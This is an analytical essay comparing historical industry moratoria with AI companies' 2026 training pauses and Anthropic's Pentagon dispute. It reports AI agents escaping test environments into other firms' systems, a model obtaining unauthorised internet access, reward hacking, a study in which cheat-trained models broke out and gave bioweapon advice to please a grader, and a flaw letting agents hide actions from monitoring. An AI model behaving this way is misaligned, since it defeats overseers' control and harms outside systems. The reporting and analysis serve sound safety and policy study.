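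The department also has a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a company's management. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. If so, that was a poor arrangement for a battlefield. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, objected to a critical supplier reserving "control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

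Michael argued on television on 20 November that a supplier that forbids weapons work is of little use to the many companies in the department's supply chain that develop weapons. But he described Anthropic's terms as ruling out battlefield management and weapons development in general, which is much broader than the two uses in the court record.

These arguments are a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. Thayer likewise accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The arguments also support keeping Claude out of weapons systems, including those that contractors build, but they do not justify barring contractors from using Claude for unrelated commercial work. Critics of the FASCSA ruling worry about how far its logic extends. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)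 asks whether a logistics firm would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

The argument about reliability is also in tension with Anthropic's own warning that Claude might fail in autonomous weapons. A department that fears failure in combat has reason to take the developer's warning seriously, even if its own officers make the final decision.

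### What refusal cost

Anthropic stood to lose much more than its July 2025 contract, which was worth at most $200 million. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic gave these figures in a lawsuit, where it had a strong incentive to emphasize the damage. Lin's injunctions have blocked the broadest measures since March.

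Anthropic could afford the loss. On 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq after raising $81.3 billion, the most raised in any stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company, or one that sold mainly to the government, might have had to give in by the deadline. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

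Google suffered no comparable consequences in 2018, when the Pentagon gave the work to others. In both cases the buyer had alternatives, so the refusals did little to limit what the military could do, although Anthropic's did force a public argument about autonomous weapons and surveillance. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but OpenAI went ahead with its agreement. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures protected companies that stopped producing CFCs from being undercut. In 2026, by contrast, the US government penalised Anthropic for refusing and gave its business to a competitor.

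## Pauses in AI training and release, 2023–2026

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it limited what one customer could do with a finished model. That same year, Anthropic and OpenAI also halted parts of their work on new models, though no law required it. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer and for eleven days from late September. Anthropic delayed the first stage of its next model by at least six weeks. These halts were short even compared with the seven months that biologists waited in 1974, but a lead in AI may last only a few months.

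### Promises to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. No laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Each laboratory might have preferred a joint pause to a race, but the signatories could not assure any of them that the others would stop.

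Six months later Anthropic promised conditional pauses in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the policy as the first of its kind. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and would withhold any model it found too risky until it had adequate safeguards. It also pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell short. The policy improved on the open letter by tying the start and end of a pause to test results instead of dates, but Anthropic designed and ran the tests and could rewrite the policy.

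In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that sorted models into safety levels, and it promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, although it had not published the detailed tests that were supposed to show when a model was approaching the fourth level. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version of the policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

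Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), an unsigned blog post, notes that Anthropic instead published a safety roadmap of "public goals" rather than commitments. The post summarizes the company's reasoning as a refusal to be the only one following the rules. That concern is fair, since a laboratory that stops alone leaves the market to the others. But Amodei later wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so unless a few months counts as a significant lead, Anthropic would hardly ever have to pause.

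By June Anthropic had also offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the newsletter Tech Trenches. The newsletter, written by a software engineer who is sceptical of AI companies' warnings, called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept". Such a promise can work between two firms, but with half a dozen, one refusal frees all of them from it.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing a model's development at a "Critical" level of risk until it had worked out further safeguards. According to gu-log, OpenAI and Google copied Anthropic's idea of a safety framework, but its claim that no other company promised to stop training is therefore not quite right. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a firmer written promise to pause than Anthropic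 did, and it soon had to act on it.

### Delays before the summer of 2026

AI companies have held back finished models before. According to the newsletter mtslive, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse and kept GPT-4 back for seven months of testing. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei estimated in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

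Anthropic had also interrupted internal work. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model practises tasks in "environments", each with its own rules and scoring. If the scoring is faulty, the model may learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In February Anthropic noticed signs of this in Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments as faulty and allowed them back into use only after they were repaired.

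Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these measures, along with a security drive that moved about 150 engineers off product work. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. These were sensible precautions with clear exit conditions, but Anthropic admits that they did not cover the tests that outside companies ran on its models, where the trouble occurred in July.

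The main halts of 2026 had different causes and very different scopes:

| Halt | Prompted by | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | An incident and a risk threshold | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Better monitoring and isolation, more evidence of safe behaviour |
| Anthropic, summer | Incidents during tests | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, riskier RL environments | Several weeks for most | New safeguards, in some cases a review by hand |
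| OpenAI, September | An incident in training | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Gap closed and further attack tests done |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | Planned October release | Open | None reported |
| Anthropic, November | Precaution | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress |

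### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

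On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused some of the work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

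OpenAI announced the wider halt on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models "intended for deployment". The company described the pause in the past tense, so the public probably learned of it only after it ended. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards, as did other research and product work.

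OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and disclosed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), when it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. That day it also confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said it would release the model soon, with tighter limits on its cyber skills.

The conditions for resuming depend on whether the break-in or the risk threshold caused the pause. A company responding to a break-in can reasonably resume once it has fixed the vulnerability. If it paused because a model is dangerously capable, it needs safeguards that match the capability, and fixing one vulnerability does not show that it has them. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", referring to the best-known victim of the break-in. But the first halts came straight after the incident, before OpenAI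 had reached its conclusion about Astra. The incident probably explains why OpenAI stopped so abruptly, and the conclusion about Astra probably explains why it kept the largest run on hold.

Before the release, OpenAI presented some evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor. It set up decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The difference is large and the test is relevant, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident and graded the results itself. A model that behaves well in a known kind of trap can also still behave badly elsewhere.

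The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimated that its monitoring needs extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use when they run. If running those models took a fifth of a laboratory's computing power, monitoring them would take 4 percent of the total, or about as much over a year as stopping all computing for two weeks. OpenAI has not published the share of its computing power that the monitored models use.

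No outside body had to approve the restart. Gina Neff, who runs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge University, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reported. She asked whether voluntary safeguards can work without government oversight. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but said the details and follow-through would matter.

### Anthropic's halt of tests and RL environments

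OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to examine its own records. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by another company, and reported them on 30 July. A few days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing.

Anthropic paused all outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August, both sets of cyber tests were running again and most RL training had resumed, but some environments first needed a manual review or a better monitoring tool. Outside testers must now try to break out of their own test environments before testing begins, and tell the model explicitly what it may not touch.

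Faulty training environments can plausibly do serious damage, so removing them is more useful than a general halt after which a company trains on the same tasks. To find out what such environments do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real ones in which it was possible to cheat. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that satisfied the grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave nearly as badly. The experiment does not show that faulty environments caused the July incidents, since Anthropic chose environments that it knew allowed cheating. The company says only that such environments were probably part of the cause.

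Anthropic's halt was narrower than OpenAI's, and the company said less about its dates. Anthropic planned an independent review of the incidents by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, but did not make resumption depend on it.

### Eleven days from 20 September

The most far-reaching halt began less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. On 20 September a model in training obtained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would not resume training that model. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date of the incident as 2 September, but the later date comes from OpenAI's report and fits the length of the pause.)

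OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the company's report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). Inference means running a model after training. The scope of the pause is somewhat unclear. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, OpenAI could have continued pretraining, which does not involve tools. The company later said it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference", which suggests that neither pretraining nor its service to customers had stopped.

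Before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and red-team the system, which means attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, moved between systems and escaped to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, barred internet access during frontier training and resumed on 1 October.

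This is the best evidence that a pause of this length can be useful. If OpenAI had closed only the original gap and kept training, it would have relied on barriers that its own models could cross. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the work helped others too.

It is less clear whether eleven days were enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected its products' safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood published these findings on 22 October,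 and OpenAI disclosed the next day that it had been training again for three weeks.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model, to the public in October. On 28 September, during the pause, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its "most aligned model to date" and had singled out how well it kept to such limits.

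A halt like this costs a company more directly than a pause in training, because the company has already paid for most of the work and could be selling the model. This halt was also a precaution, since OpenAI acted on test results before the public had access to the model. But the reports don't mention any test the model would have to pass before release, so it is unclear whether OpenAI postponed this version or abandoned it for a better one.

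### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The company wanted more time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

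He did not regard it as a pause in AI development, which he still considered "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The rule addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors and each generation may speed up the next. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and that he wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. As a third measure, Anthropic held back the general release of some newer models until it had become better at detecting misuse.

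Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had the year before. At that rate, six weeks bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025. But Anthropic would not lose all of that progress, because it can continue RL training on its existing models during the delay.

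The newsletter Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day pretraining began. The strongest evidence that Anthropic moved the date is its share prospectus of 26 October, in which it told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to guard against theft. Even Tech Trenches accepts this as evidence, because a company risks being sued for a false statement in a prospectus. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before presenting it to the public as an example for the industry.

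Product releases continued with little disruption in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before listing its shares.

Those shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. The rise shows at most that the announcement did not frighten investors, not that they saw the delay as good for business. They had been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for a month. MSCI was also adding Anthropic to some of its stock indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. 3M's shares had also risen on the day it gave up PFOS.

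Anthropic's decision is the closest of the 2026 halts to what the 2023 signatories asked for, because the company delayed pretraining as a precaution. Competition also makes this kind of halt the hardest to sustain. After a break-in, a laboratory has urgent reasons of its own to stop, including the risk of lawsuits and of another break-in, whether or not its rivals do. A laboratory that waits as a precaution bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit.

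### What rivals did

In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, publicly supported Amodei's first essay and endorsed a slower pace. But according to the news site ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in mid-September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

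None of the endorsements led to a matching halt. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, when Anthropic was already postponing its pretraining. Google claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Companies plan releases well in advance, so the dates do not prove that anyone took advantage of a rival's pause. But there is no sign that Google postponed anything because Anthropic had.

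The first company to stop did affect its rivals in other ways. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search for incidents of its own, and it found some. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies then traced part of the problem to their RL environments and built similar tools to detect escapes. When Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees', OpenAI made the same promise. Such measures are easier to copy than a pause because they don't require a company to stop work.

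Amodei thinks good practices can spread through hiring. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they fit in. Competition for recruits could explain why laboratories copy each other's safety reports and evaluators. A pause is harder to spread this way because a rival would have to give up several weeks of progress to attract the same recruits.

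The gap between laboratories affects the overall speed of AI development more than their intentions do. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing the frontier as influencing when AI above a given level of ability is first developed in a country or in the world. Suppose one laboratory would reach that level in ten months and its nearest rival in twelve. A six-week pause by the leader would delay the new AI by six weeks, but a six-month pause would delay it by only two months, because the rival would get there first. A laboratory that pauses alone can therefore delay the frontier by no more than its own lead, and a laboratory in second place cannot delay it at all.

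Amodei estimates that the largest possible delay within the United States is a few months. Chinese laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months behind, so even a pause by every American company would face a similar limit. The calculation leaves out some effects of pausing. The leader may also stop publishing results that its rivals use, which would slow them down, or it may give them a chance to hire its staff. But the calculation shows why OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that it was important to build tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries".

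### Deciding alone and agreeing together

In its August statement, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of pacing. Pacing within a company means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Pacing across the industry means a common process that keeps companies from competing by lowering their standards. Anthropic wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for industry-wide pacing as soon as possible.

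The word "lawful" is there because a joint pause may breach section 1 of the Sherman Act, unlike a company's own decision to delay. A company that decides alone can announce the delay, explain it and say it hopes others will follow.

A plaintiff challenging the pauses of 2026 would therefore have to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the US Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts suggesting that they had agreed on it. The AI companies did not behave very similarly. OpenAI stopped RL training in the summer and in September, after its own incidents, and Anthropic put off pretraining two months later. Google kept releasing models. The September endorsements would help a plaintiff more, since the heads of competing companies had publicly told one another that they wanted to go slower. But they named no dates or amounts, and their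 companies' later conduct does not look much like the result of a secret deal.

The same facts that protect the companies also explain why their pauses had little combined effect. An effective joint pause would need a common start date, an agreed scope and a way to check compliance, and each of these would be evidence of an agreement. Lobbying Congress is safer for the companies because American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in early September, as Reuters reported, and Amodei's November essay was largely a proposal for legislation.

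### The charge of regulatory capture

Anyone who asks for such a law invites suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to make rules that benefit the industry. In October 2025, long before the pauses, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and disagreed with it. He thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology.

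A sincere company can still propose rules that suit it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made this point about the November essay. In Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, he argued that rules for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but had not discussed how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it.

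The objection is stronger against some of Amodei's proposals than others. The mandatory risk assessments and testing he wants do carry the kind of fixed costs that Sacks has objected to. But the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to companies whose models advance the frontier, and it would most affect those that rely most on AI for their research. Anthropic is one of them, and says that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code it adds to its systems. Anthropic would have a small advantage over its rivals because it already waits 14 days, but it would still have to add 46 to 76 more, so the proposal would be a poor way to raise its rivals' costs.

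Anthropic's record on state laws is mixed. In his essay, Amodei opposed a federal law that would broadly prevent states from regulating AI, and said that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both positions leave Anthropic exposed to more regulation and lawsuits. But a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which leaked earlier in the autumn, would have overridden significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz did not think the bill was clearly better than passing nothing. He also relayed critic Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, including the company's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered with a list of his own, which included the delay of Mythos.

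Other critics think Anthropic restrains itself too little. The commentator Liron Shapira accepts that its employees are worried about AI, but argues that by building it anyway they make it seem acceptable for anyone to do so. Mowshowitz wants outside evaluators to have more power. He welcomed the laboratories' promise to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but found that they were not fully keeping it, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Without that access, an evaluator could not confirm that a laboratory had delayed a training run or kept a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days.

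Mowshowitz also questions Amodei's main reason for rejecting a full pause, which is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This argument applies only to an American pause that China does not join, and Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support a pause that includes China.

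## The cases compared, and how far they apply to AI

Three of the seven cases involve several companies that behaved differently, so some cells in the table give more than one answer.

| Case | Length | Scope | Revenue at stake | Substitute | Exit condition | Outside check | What rivals did | Law that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaded petrol**, 1925–26 | 9–16 months | All US sales of the additive | Small; about 1% of US petrol | Ordinary petrol | A committee's report, not binding | Publicly funded study | Had no leaded petrol to withdraw | Optional state rules; federal limits decades later |
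| **Recombinant DNA**, 1974–75 | 7 months | Two types of experiment | None yet | Other experiments | A conference | None | Main competitors joined | Grant conditions; one city's law; no federal law |
| **CFCs** (DuPont), from 1988 | Permanent, after almost 8 years of winding down | All CFCs, in developed countries | 2% of revenue | In development | None (permanent) | Treaty caps on each country's output | Came under the same treaty; two German firms set earlier dates | Treaty of 1987, tightened in 1990 |
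| **PFOS** (3M), from 2000 | Permanent | PFOS and PFOA, no other PFAS | 2% of sales | Yes, within months | None (permanent) | Regulators, blood surveys | Several sold alternatives; DuPont made PFOA, China PFOS | US rules in 2002, treaty in 2009 |
| **Facial recognition**, from 2020 | Amazon, Microsoft: over 6 years; IBM: arguably 3 | Mainly US police, with exceptions | Undisclosed, probably small | Amazon: partners' products | Microsoft: strong regulation; others: none | None | Specialists kept selling | City and state limits; no federal law |
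| **AI for weapons**, from 2018 | Google: 6 years 8 months; Anthropic: continuing | Google: weapons, some surveillance; Anthropic: two uses | Google: up to $250m a year; Anthropic: billions, by its estimate | Other customers and military work | None | None | Took the work | None; the government penalised Anthropic |
| **AI training pauses**, 2026 | 11 days to at least 6 weeks; one release still shelved | Some training, some tests, one release | Main product, delayed | Existing models | Companies' own safety criteria | Partial reviews, none binding | No matching halts | None so far |

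CFCs and, to a lesser degree, PFOS are the only cases in which a company stopped for good and much of the rest of its industry stopped too. Amazon and Microsoft have kept their limits for over six years, but the specialist vendors carried on selling. The biologists' moratorium covered the main competitors from the start but ended after seven months.

### Little revenue at stake

No company in the table permanently gave up its main product. DuPont and 3M each gave up about 2 percent of their sales, and Amazon and Microsoft probably gave up much less. Google's weapons pledge also fits this pattern, at least for the years it lasted.

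But some companies with little to lose resisted stopping or later resumed. DuPont defended CFCs for almost thirteen years, although it earned little from them. IBM later took a contract for police face matching. Ethyl's owners had sold little leaded petrol when they stopped, but they resumed within sixteen months because they expected a huge market. Expected revenue may therefore matter more than current revenue. Anthropic is the main exception among companies with much to lose, since it refused the Pentagon's terms at a cost it estimated in the billions.

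Revenue also helps to explain why rivals don't follow, since Clearview depended on police sales and DuPont on PFOA.

### A profitable substitute

CFCs fit this explanation best, and methyl bromide supports it as a contrasting case. The same treaty covered both, but the makers of methyl bromide had no substitute to sell and fought for exemptions. PFOS fits too, because many of 3M's customers could switch to another product instead of another supplier.

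Some moratoria have held without a full substitute for the original product. Microsoft's ban on selling face recognition to American police has held, although the company sells them nothing in its place. Halon production ended before chemical replacements were fully on the market. Where a substitute does exist, it helps only if it earns about as much as the original. Ethyl's owners could sell ordinary petrol and still preferred to go back to lead. DuPont's substitutes for CFCs did not earn enough until governments promised to take cheap CFCs off the market, so even in the case that best supports the substitute explanation, the profit depended on a law.

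### Few actors

The biologists could stop together because the leading gene cloners were few enough to sign one letter. Germany's only two CFC producers settled on the same end date, and eight companies joined the PFOA programme.

Ethyl is the clearest counterexample. It was the only supplier of its additive and could have waited for years without losing a customer to a competitor. Having few companies in a market makes an agreement easier to reach but doesn't give any of them a reason to want one. The number of companies can also grow, as it did when Chinese firms began making PFOS.

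### A credible threat of law

The threat of law explains the timing of more halts than any other factor in the table. DuPont began supporting a treaty in 1986, when it expected American rules, and 3M decided to stop within weeks of the EPA demanding a solution. The biologists at Asilomar also feared legislation. Ethyl resumed sales when the threat eased, after the committee found no grounds for a ban.

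The prospect of regulation does not explain every case. Google made its pledge under pressure from its own employees, when no law was in prospect. The facial recognition moratoria continued after a federal law was no longer a serious prospect. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work under a president who opposed a slowdown.

Laws did more to spread restraint than the threat of laws did, because the city bans on police face recognition and the CFC treaty also bound the rivals of companies that held back.

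### Someone able to check

Outside verification explains little about how long a halt lasts. Nobody inspected the biologists' laboratories, and Amazon's halt isn't audited either. Ethyl's sales were the easiest to observe because they took place at roadside pumps, yet its halt was one of the shorter ones.

Outside checking mainly matters for how much a promise covers in practice. Amazon and IBM had no outside inspector, so they could interpret their own promises narrowly. When 3M phased out PFOS, scientists could measure the result in people's blood without the company's cooperation.

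### How much seven cases can show

Having little at stake probably best explains which companies stopped and did not resume, while law, helped by substitutes, best explains when others followed. The evidence for this is weak because there are only seven cases, and five explanations, each present or absent, allow 32 combinations. The causes also overlap. When DuPont gave up CFCs, it had little revenue at stake, few competitors and a substitute on the way, and it faced expected legislation and a treaty that monitored production, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

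The cases are not independent either. DuPont appears in three of them, as the maker of the lead additive, CFCs and PFOA, and Anthropic and Google each appear in two. All seven are known because a company or a group of scientists made an announcement, so the selection misses dangerous projects that companies dropped quietly. It also leaves out companies that faced similar warnings and never stopped, which could make restraint look more common than it is.

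### Evidence from voluntary industry programmes

Studies of voluntary environmental programmes avoid some of these problems, because they compare hundreds of companies that joined a programme with others that did not. The best-known subject is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association set up in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for emissions. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, and no outsider checked compliance. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had expelled nobody for falling short.

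King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster. They used federal records of toxic releases from 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the size of spill that companies had to report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year. Each factory's score was the difference between its actual and predicted emissions, so large factories did not score badly just because of their size.

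Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known ones. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or factories, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress that non-members were making too.

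Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought the earlier study was hard to interpret because its fixed-differences test relied on the few factories whose membership changed, and on unreliable production figures. A factory whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio of new output to old as 0.8, 8 or 80. To separate the effect of joining from differences between companies that join and those that don't, they also looked at the circumstances of a company's other factories. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it may be more likely to join, which also enrols its plant in Louisiana. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up the Louisiana plant. The method assumes that cutting pollution at one of a company's plants does not make it much cheaper to cut pollution at another.

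The study's data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Responsible Care members' plants did no better than equivalent plants outside the program. In some versions of the analysis, their air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher, which would cancel about a year of the average decline in pollution. The program looked successful on a simple comparison because toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants and by 2.6 percent elsewhere.

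The chemical industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by noting that it had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle (2002). Lenox credited the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

Government sponsorship does not guarantee better results. Factories in Performance Track, an EPA programme for supposed environmental leaders, were no more responsible than similar factories outside it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2014). But in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that participants' environmental performance depended on how rigorously a programme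 was governed. Some of this difference may be due to selection, since a strict programme could deter companies that don't intend to change.

King and Lenox thought that voluntary programmes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Their example was the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which another scholar had judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, which competed little on price, and a federal regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

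These programmes asked companies to improve rather than stop, so they resemble the AI companies' safety frameworks more than a pause. A halt is also usually easier to observe than an improvement. The programmes suggest that checking compliance matters more than the seven cases alone would indicate, at least when the promise is vague and many companies share it. King and Lenox described such a programme as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless members look alike.

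### AI on the same five points

Frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and no company in the table has permanently given up anything comparable. Expected revenue may be an even greater obstacle to a pause, as it was for Ethyl. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* noted in September 2026 that both companies were seeking market dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Google could wait more easily because it has other large businesses, but it kept releasing models throughout the autumn.

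No product does the work of a more capable model without the danger, but a company that stops training can use its computers to serve customers with the models it already has. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals for regulation builds on this. It would require laboratories to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Raising the minimum for customers to 100 percent would amount to a pause in frontier training. A company that stopped training would keep earning, but only until customers found a better model elsewhere. Like DuPont's replacements for CFCs, existing models are worth more to a company that stops if its rivals have to stop too.

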